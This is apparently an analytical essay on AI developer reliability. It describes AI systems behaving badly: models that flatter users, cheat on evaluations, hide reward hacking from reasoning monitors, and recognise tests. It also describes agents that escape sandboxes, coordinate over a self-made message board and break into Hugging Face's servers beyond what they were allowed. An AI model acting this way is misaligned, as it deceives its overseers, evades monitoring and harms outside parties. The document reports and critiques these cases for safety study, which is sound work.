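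Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose a problem has a five-digit answer and the model earns a point only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When the researchers gave partial credit, the jumps in arithmetic became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules.

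Many of the jumps in capability can be explained as artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, but real harm is often all-or-nothing too, so the danger can still rise sharply. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to take over a network has not taken it over. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes all 32 about 3% of the time, while one that succeeds 98% of the time completes them about 52% of the time. A small, smooth improvement at each step can therefore turn an unlikely attack into a likely one.

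A developer could forecast such a jump from the underlying smooth improvement, but only if it knew beforehand which steps the task requires and how success at each depends on loss. Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast, because they depend partly on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers, which the loss does not measure.

The dispute has therefore moved from whether the jumps are real to whether anyone can predict them, and the sceptics have the better case for now. Don't Worry About the Vase records that when OpenAI published its losses, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but a developer would have to know which ones to expect in order to prepare safeguards.

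### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces how a small commercial model answered particular questions. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is causal knowledge, because they predicted the effect of an intervention and then observed it.

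But the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of those prompts were short. Explaining one answer also does not show an engineer what else the model might do. Reactor engineers could list what had to fail before a reactor released most of its radioactive material, but nobody has a comparable list of conditions for a model to cause serious harm.

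To monitor models, developers rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer or act, which is convenient because a second model can read it and raise an alarm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, found in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what the written reasoning shows. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind that post, that some properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they expected.

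In a steady technology, causal knowledge tends to grow with experience. Here, one of its main sources may be shrinking.

A small change to a model can also affect its behavior well beyond the examples used to make the change. In METR's *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026), researchers gave four reasoning models a little extra training in following instructions about how to write their reasoning. On tasks unlike those in the training, the models' average success at following such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, which is still low. This spread matters because an engineer who wants to keep relying on old evidence after a change must know what the change left unaffected.

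### How well evidence survives a new version

A developer can learn slowly and still accumulate knowledge if each version behaves much like the last. The published comparisons suggest that dangerous behaviour often changes too much between versions for this to work.

Anthropic places its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and records how often they use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement, but it made Mythos 5's record a very poor guide to Mythos 5.2. An assessor who averaged the two rates would estimate 21% for Mythos 5.2, about seven times too high. If the next version got worse by as much, the same method would greatly underestimate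 its rate.

AISI saw an equally large change in the opposite direction. Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while both Astra models broke in on every completed run. EconoTimes reports 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with a twelfth run cut short by a technical fault, and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

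Eleven successes in a row are a small sample, but enough to put GPT-6 Astra's success rate above 76% with 95% confidence. The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. This makes the result a weaker forecast of real attacks, but it affects the comparison between versions much less, because GPT-5.6 Sol was the control in the same evaluation.

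Another evaluator, Irregular, found a more gradual change. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on tasks involving real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any tasks in the top category. The difficulty labels are rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones. Still, Schaeffer's argument would lead us to expect moderate gains on separate tasks alongside a jump from never to always succeeding at a long attack.

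A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. AISI tested two checkpoints (states saved during training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later in 6. With only ten attempts each, this difference could be due to chance. The later checkpoint also passed a test of industrial control systems in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had passed that test, so this is better evidence of a real difference.

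Whether evidence about one model carries over to the next seems to depend on what the evidence is meant to show. Once a model can do something, its successors usually can too, so GPT-6 Astra's success was a good guide to GPT-6.2 Astra's. But a model's failures are a bad guide to what its successors will fail at. A thousand failed attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol would have been almost no evidence that GPT-6 Astra would fail. This is a problem for safety, because a developer that releases a model on the grounds that it cannot do serious damage is relying on the kind of evidence that carries over least.

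The table applies the formula n/(1 − r) to different kinds of use. Its figures are illustrative and assume that, during each version's life, staff check 300,000 answers to common requests and 300 cases of a rare, high-stakes situation, and find no failures.

| Kind of use | Carry-over (r) | Evidence levels off at | Lowest possible 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common requests | 0% | 300,000 cases | 1 in 100,000 |
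| Common requests | 50% | 600,000 cases | 1 in 200,000 |
| Rare situations | 0% | 300 cases | 1 in 100 |
| Rare situations | 50% | 600 cases | 1 in 200 |
| Rare situations | 99% | 30,000 cases | 1 in 10,000 |

For common requests, such as summarizing a document, it hardly matters whether evidence from earlier versions carries over, because the developer soon has evidence from the new one. In this part of its work, a developer is more like air traffic control than NASA.

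Rare situations might include an agent finding a password it should not use, or a user patiently assembling a weapon from innocent-looking questions. Even if 99% of the evidence about these situations carried over from each version to the next, there would always be less of it than there is about common requests. It would take about 300 versions to approach its maximum, which is 50 years at two months per version. If agents met such a situation a million times a year, an upper bound of 1 in 200 on the failure rate would still allow 5,000 failures a year.

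The real bounds are probably worse because the trials are not independent. Every copy of a version has the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. A faulty version is therefore a problem everywhere it runs until somebody corrects or withdraws it, whereas a badly trained pilot is a problem on only one carrier.

### Feedback, and models that suspect a test

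Developers get a lot of feedback, and some of it is as fast as a carrier crew's. Code that a model writes either runs or crashes. People complain about useless answers, and staff can see within hours whether customers are abandoning a new version.

But quick feedback is not always accurate. In an experiment titled *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of some software projects to judge AI-written changes that had all passed an automatic test. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. A company that trained and judged its models only by such tests would overestimate the quality of their work.

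Models also sometimes get good results by breaking the rules. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task or explicitly prohibited. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI had tested tried to cheat at least occasionally on its cybersecurity evaluations, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Unless testers check for cheating, they will record some violations as successes.

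The most important feedback is about rare and harmful behaviour. Developers cannot wait for such behaviour to appear in real use, so they construct situations in which a model could misbehave and watch what it does. These tests work only if the model behaves as it would elsewhere. Nobody can assume this of a frontier model, whereas arresting gear stops an aircraft the same way whether or not an inspector is on deck.

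In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents investigate 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, and they often noticed that the environment looked fake or that the task looked like a trap. AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a behavioural test.

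Much of the evidence from testing could be lost if a model suspects that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs but suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion does not affect its behaviour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 failure in 333 runs. But if the model might behave differently when it suspects nothing, only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it behaves then, and the upper bound rises to about 1 in 14. More runs of the same kind would help very little, because testers would need about 25 to get one more in which the model suspected nothing.

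The loss may be smaller than this. A model may mention that it could be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. It may also suspect tests during real work, and if it did so equally often there, the test runs would be a fair sample of real use. A developer can check whether the suspicion changes behaviour by making tests look more realistic or by altering the model's internal state to suppress the suspicion. Both methods require some of the causal knowledge that is scarce.

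The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox results is too large to dismiss, but part of it could reflect better recognition of tests rather than better behaviour. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The programs Littlewood and Strigini discussed had rare faults that testing was unlikely to reach, but they did not adapt to the tests. As frontier models improve in general ability, they can get better at adapting to tests, which makes the tests a worse measure of their behavior. A developer can therefore run more tests on each version than on the last and still learn less about how it will behave.

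### Which procedures are written down

Planning a training run is probably the most settled procedure at a frontier developer. Engineers train small models, fit a curve to their losses, use it to choose the size of the large model, and check whether the large model's loss follows the prediction. They have done this for several generations of models, and they notice a departure from the curve much as an aircraft carrier's crew notices an odd phrase on the radio. The procedure protects the company's investment, but it was not designed to catch dangerous behaviour. A model can break out of a sandbox even if its loss followed the predicted curve perfectly during training.

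Safety procedures are newer, but a growing number are in writing. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama, Chen and Xu, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, summarizes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. Companies also write down thresholds. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI defines "Critical" cyber capability as the ability to turn a high-level goal into a novel attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. OpenAI judged that both Astra models had reached this threshold, and AISI's results were consistent with that judgment.

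Some researchers now write down why they trust a safeguard, as Naval Reactors does for its requirements. *Implementing and Evaluating a Basic Per-Action Monitor for Safer Evals* (Haskins, Saurous and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each action of an AI agent and can block it. The paper lists the claims that must hold for the monitor to work, the evidence for each one and the gaps that remain. If someone later changes the agent, an engineer can use the list to check which claims still hold. However, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, so a procedure may be written down before anyone knows how well it works.

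Companies share much less than air traffic controllers do. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits on loss, and that each commit not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's curve in reply, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would give a company reason to push reinforcement learning harder, and Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. The two companies currently cannot compare their numbers because they measure loss on different data.

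The hardest part is repeating the same test, which testers have to do to compare one version with the next, because models soon become too capable for it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built a series of harder networks, and by 1 December two models had solved the hardest of them. Once every new model passes a test, testers can no longer use it to tell which is more dangerous, and they have to start a new record with a new test. The crew of the *Enterprise* could count 250,000 landings because a landing in 1987 was still much the same task as one in the 1960s.

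## Four failures at AI developers: unknown technology or known lapses?

The space shuttle was experimental, but both of its fatal accidents came from problems that engineers had already seen. AI developers also work with new technology, and its novelty is an obvious and sometimes convenient explanation for their accidents. Four incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often AI developers fail because nobody understands the technology, and how often a careful company could have avoided the failure.

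### A model that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the behaviour to a combination of changes that had each looked like an improvement when engineers tested them separately. One change rewarded the model when users gave its answers a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Perrow described this sort of interaction, and engineers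 could not have found it by testing the changes one at a time.

But OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it. Automated tests of its behaviour looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and measures how they react, they seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the experienced staff who talk to each model before release. They said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly mentioned sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

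OpenAI went ahead because users in the A/B test had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call". The test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on what pleased users. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both the training and the test.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's written principles for its models discourage sycophancy, but no test before release measured it. Like Roger Boisjoly before the *Challenger* launch, the testers had a worry they could not quantify. The stakes were much lower than with *Challenger*, and OpenAI could reverse its decision.

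By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. As with the FAA's old Host computers, having a working earlier version made a bad change much less harmful.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when the measurements looked good, and to let volunteers try some versions early. One of its lessons was that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". In other words, OpenAI cannot use the size of an update to judge how much a model's behaviour will change, so it does not know how much of its old evidence still applies.

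### Three faults in the software around Claude

In August 2025 some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's own account, attributes the problem to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models, not to a new model version. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. Each kind needs its own adjustments, and Anthropic has strict standards for keeping the results equivalent.

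The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes the three faults. The software sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and chose poorer responses more often than it should have.

Anthropic's status page, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), gives dates for two problems. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and got worse from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported that engineers had found the root causes and deployed a fix for each.

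OpenAI noticed its mistake in two days, but Anthropic took about three weeks to start investigating. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and began investigating in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent. The main reason for the difference is probably that Anthropic's problem affected fewer people. Suppose users normally complain about 5% of answers, and a fault raises this to 50% for one request in a hundred. The overall complaint rate rises only from 5% to about 5.5%, which could easily be normal weekly variation.

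The technology also made the faults harder to find. A phone company can count the calls that fail, but a language model's answers vary in quality even when everything is working, so one poor answer does not show that anything is broken.

The faults were ordinary, though. Any large online service can send a request to the wrong server. The FAA changes its technology far more slowly, but its new en-route system had similar faults. Anthropic also knew that running one model on three kinds of chips could cause discrepancies, so it had standards for equivalence. It admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

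### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Models in training sometimes find a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. They often mention the shortcut in their written reasoning, where a monitor can see it. If a penalty for shortcuts also applies to the reasoning, the model can avoid it either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

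*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty of this kind accidentally reached the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

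These figures are worse together than they look separately. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, mentioning 89 and leaving out 11. If the signs of shortcuts are a fair guide to their number, it took 126 at the end, mentioning about 80 and leaving out about 46. Unmentioned shortcuts therefore roughly quadrupled. Mentioned ones fell by only about 10%, so most of the 61% drop probably came from the model describing its shortcuts more briefly or in different words. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

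Google also looked at a comparable run from after it had stopped exposing the reasoning in this way, and the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout that run. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The penalized run was not part of any production model, so it harmed nobody. But it was also small, and the effect in a large model could be bigger or smaller.

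Researchers already knew about the hazard. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"*, an interview with Jack Rae, a technical lead on the earlier Gemini 2.5, mentions a discussion of whether developers should avoid such pressure on a model's reasoning, as OpenAI had recently argued they should. Anthropic has made the same mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic trained against the chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. Redwood blames Anthropic's processes rather than a lack of knowledge.

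Two companies have therefore made this mistake at least three times. The mistake is simply to give a grading program text it should not have, and an automatic check on the program's input might catch it. It is hard to notice from the results, because the penalty removes the remarks that would have revealed the shortcuts. Google now cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

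### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. OpenAI wanted to find the limit of its models' abilities, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in the versions customers use. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

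Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found one another through a software store they all used. The agents turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems.

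Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how their tasks were scored. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had worked out the expected answers by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. The program made no such check, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was growing joined in.

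OpenAI had several warnings. The table follows OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alarm led responders to agents in an ExploitGym run, who were using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
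| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought down the store, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | Took the store offline, blocked known flaws and later rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and built a new message board | Did not detect this until after the attack |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect this at the time |
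| 19–20 July | Another alarm led OpenAI to the agents' activity | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Agents first got onto the internet this way on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in began, and a team at OpenAI noticed around the same time. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in a shorter public statement the same day it wrote that they "should have".

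An earlier response might also have changed the model. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while the first message board existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model. It found that serious cases of unauthorized communication had increased during the run, and that agents had sometimes earned rewards by breaking into parts of their environment. OpenAI's training probably strengthened these habits for weeks after its staff first saw signs of them.

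OpenAI already had programs that read models' reasoning and raise alarms, but it did not run them on these tests. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI was already writing about reward hacking a decade ago.

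Two of OpenAI's estimates of what these safeguards would have achieved are probably optimistic. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after the incident, so the result may partly reflect testing them on a case they had already seen. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. That is a big improvement, but with tens of thousands of agents running, a hundredfold reduction from 700 would still leave seven, and a handful of agents made the most important discoveries in the attack.

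Other parts of the incident were new. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the software store and at Hugging Face. OpenAI believes their cooperation came from training in which agents legitimately work together on one task. But these agents had separate tasks, and some risked failing their own to help the others. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of its kind.

OpenAI responded with much broader changes than it made after the GPT-4o update. It paused some training, cut off more of its research computers from the internet and began teaching models to stop when a task is impossible. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Staff who receive the most severe kind of alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The burden of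 proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue, as the Columbia board wanted.

### Sorting the causes

The table divides the main causes into unavoidable ignorance, knowledge people had but did not apply, and ordinary engineering error.

| Incident | Unavoidable ignorance | Knowledge not applied | Engineering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | How the separate changes would combine | No test for sycophancy; testers' doubts overruled | – |
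| Claude | – | – | Three software faults; checks that missed the decline |
| Gemini | – | – | A penalty applied to the wrong text |
| Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in software; cooperation between agents with separate tasks | Monitors not running; warnings not followed up; impossible tasks left in the test | A login shared by many agents; training that rewarded rule-breaking |

Of the 15 causes, three are unavoidable ignorance, five are failures to apply existing knowledge, and seven are engineering errors. Someone else could divide them differently. The Gemini accident could count as a failure to apply existing knowledge, since researchers knew about the hazard, but I counted it as an engineering error because nobody decided to take the risk.

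In both incidents where ignorance played a part, people had a chance to learn of the problem before most of the harm was done. GPT-4o's testers sensed a problem before the release. In May, nobody could reasonably have predicted that agents at OpenAI would build a message board, but by July several employees had seen one, which made it one of Schulman's "unknown knowns". The decision of 27 June to let the run continue also looks a little like the normalization of deviance at NASA, though one decision doesn't establish a pattern.

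Observers disagree about which column matters most for the Hugging Face breach. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes missed warnings and gaps in monitoring. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both views can be right. OpenAI could probably have prevented this attack with what it knew, but more capable agents may find flaws and ways of cooperating that nobody has seen before.

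### Hindsight and selective disclosure

Warnings are much easier to recognize once people know what followed. If testers find most updates slightly off, their doubts about GPT-4o were a weak signal. If on-call staff at OpenAI see many strange alarms every week, letting the run continue on 27 June was more reasonable than it now looks. Judging either decision fairly would require a count of similar warnings that no failure followed, and no such count is public. The table therefore probably has too much in its middle column.

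The choice of incidents is biased too. Outsiders noticed three of the four. Users complained about GPT-4o and Claude, and Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Only the Gemini run became public entirely by the developer's choice. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta disclosed only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem on Claude, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*, that it doesn't typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure.

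The sample excludes failures that nobody has recognized, and a poorly understood technology probably produces more of these than a familiar one. The sample may therefore understate the role of ignorance in failures.

Companies also choose how to describe a failure. A company facing legal action has a reason to stress how unforeseeable the failure was. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week, and the technical report describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". A company that wants to reassure customers has a reason to present the failure as a lapse, since a lapse is easier to fix than a technology nobody understands.

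Independent investigators could correct for this, but their access was limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning in May, most of the response in June and early July, and the later break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note.

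The evidence that OpenAI missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. It is fairly credible because it is embarrassing to the company, but OpenAI may not have mentioned every warning. METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

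### How much would stable technology have prevented?

Each of the four incidents involved a new model, new software or a training run, so none would have happened if nothing had changed. But a frontier developer that changed nothing would have no new models to offer, and the FAA's old equipment shows that avoiding change eventually causes problems too.

If the technology had changed slowly and engineers had understood it as well as they understand a naval reactor, the three causes in the first column, a fifth of the total, would have been removed. This would have done less to prevent the seven engineering errors, though the companies would have had fewer chances to make them, and it would not have made OpenAI switch on a monitor it already had.

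A fifth is probably too low, because poor understanding also made some of the lapses more likely. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board but, unlike reactor engineers who find a leak, apparently did not see what it could lead to. GPT-4o's testers could not say what was wrong with the model. Counting these two causes as ignorance raises the share to five in 15, or a third.

Weighting the causes by harm would raise it further, though no formula can determine by how much, because the Hugging Face attack was by far the most serious incident and included two of the three original cases of ignorance. But even in that incident, OpenAI could have kept its tests stopped in early July until someone had explained what the agents were doing, which did not require a more stable technology.

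## Which parts of an AI developer could meet the condition

People who want AI developers to copy high-reliability organizations disagree about how much this would achieve, but most of them treat a developer as a single organization. Running a developer's servers has little in common with exploring new training methods. Some of its work may nearly meet the stability condition even if the company as a whole cannot.

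### What developers could copy

The most ambitious proposal, from Dietterich, is that AI and the people around it should form one high-reliability organization, with the software carrying out some of that organization's practices itself. The software would monitor its own behaviour and the team's for anomalies, and send each problem to whoever could best handle it. It would combine several different models, so that an error in one need not make the whole system wrong. It would also check for overconfidence and complacency among the staff, and could halt operations if it found them.

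Dietterich mentions only in passing that people would have to understand such a system's structure and predict its behaviour. This causal knowledge is scarce for frontier models. The Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because engineers had programmed the Aegis defence system and a crew could learn its rules, which nobody can do with a neural network.

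Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI often recommend that developers study near misses, rehearse emergencies and appoint a senior risk officer, but think this will not be enough because deep learning is neither reliable nor well understood. They care more about stopping accidents from growing into catastrophes than about preventing every accident. This is sensible, but it requires somebody to notice an accident while it is still small.

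*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about unreliable technology. It cites the high-reliability research as evidence that an organization can sometimes be safe even though its equipment has known limitations, if people actively manage them. The limitations have to be known because nobody can assign a cross-check to a failure that nobody has imagined. A carrier's crew can cross-check the arresting gear because it knows that somebody may set it wrongly. The argument works well for a chatbot's false statements, which everybody expects, but badly for something unforeseen, such as the first message board that agents build for themselves.

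Kroll and colleagues also warn that a company cannot install a safety culture as if it were an operating system. Experiments on teams have found that a devil's advocate achieves little when colleagues know the dissent is only a role. This counts against appointing reviewers to argue against each release, which is one of the easiest practices to copy. Kroll and colleagues think an objection changes the outcome only if the organization has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off were free to speak, but OpenAI had not agreed to act on what they said.

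The most pessimistic of these arguments is that a company can follow every safety process and still drift towards disaster. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) make it in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, using the examples of *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They blame pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier success, information that does not reach the people with authority, and overseers who lose their independence. They think AI developers have all four problems at once. They acknowledge that, because all their cases are disasters, they cannot show how often the same problems end harmlessly. Still, they are right that a completed checklist is evidence of safety only if its items would catch the dangerous faults.

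Companies that design computer chips or driverless cars are a closer match for an AI developer than an aircraft carrier's flight operations, which may be the wrong model. A carrier's crew repeats the same task, while an AI developer makes something new every two or three months. Chip and driverless car companies also have to decide whether a new design is ready, and a mistake can cost them billions. They often have a separate verification team, sometimes larger than the design team, whose job is to find important faults quickly. A driverless car company may start with a few streets in good weather and add harder conditions as it gathers evidence. The match is imperfect, since it is much easier to say what a chip should do than what a general-purpose model should do.

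### Units, not whole organizations

The Berkeley researchers studied subunits, as Roberts points out, and never showed that a whole organization was highly reliable. On carriers they studied flight operations, which are essential, but did not measure how reliably the crew navigated, handled weapons, or housed and fed 6,000 people. Asking whether a whole frontier developer could be a high-reliability organization therefore sets a higher standard than the researchers applied to the Navy. It is fairer to assess each of the developer's main activities separately. The ratings below are rough judgements.

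| Activity | Causal knowledge | Slow change | Frequent feedback | Settled procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving models to users | Good for the servers, poor for the answers | No, but changes are easy to reverse | Fast for outages, slow for worse answers | Mostly |
| Protecting model weights | Good | The weights are fixed, but attackers improve quickly | Poor | Mostly |
| Running large training jobs | Good for loss, poor for behaviour | Partly | Fast for loss, slow for behaviour | For loss, but new for safety |
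| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Poor | No | Fast, but hard to trust | Partly |
| Exploratory research | Poor | No | Varies | Few |

### Serving models and protecting weights

Serving is the most promising activity. Kroll and colleagues observe that large internet platforms run very reliably although they are complex and constantly changing, which is strong evidence against the strict reading of the stability condition. They credit a discipline called site reliability engineering, whose main tool is the error budget. If a company decides that its service should work 99.9% of the time, it allows about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days. If engineers use up those minutes, the company delays new features until the service is back within budget. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but they have to accept a written review afterwards. According to Kroll and colleagues, the budget works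 because leaders commit to it before there is a launch they want to protect.

An error budget only works if somebody can count the errors. This is easy for outages, but it was not easy for the faults that made Claude's answers worse in August 2025. A developer could probably still run its servers as reliably as any large internet company does.

That would be reliability in the engineer's sense, which does little for safety. Error budgets also accept some failure, such as 43 minutes a month, and no company could sensibly accept that much time in which its model helps people make pathogens. Users may add to the risk by becoming less careful. A post that Willison quotes argues that companies have begun to treat language models' output as reliable, although the models do not consistently follow instructions.

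Protecting weights looks even more stable at first. Once training ends, a version's weights are a file that does not change, and security engineers have decades of experience guarding files. Some protections don't require understanding the model. For example, if the weights are 2 terabytes and the network allows at most 10 gigabytes out a day, a thief who has to use the network would need at least 200 days to copy them.

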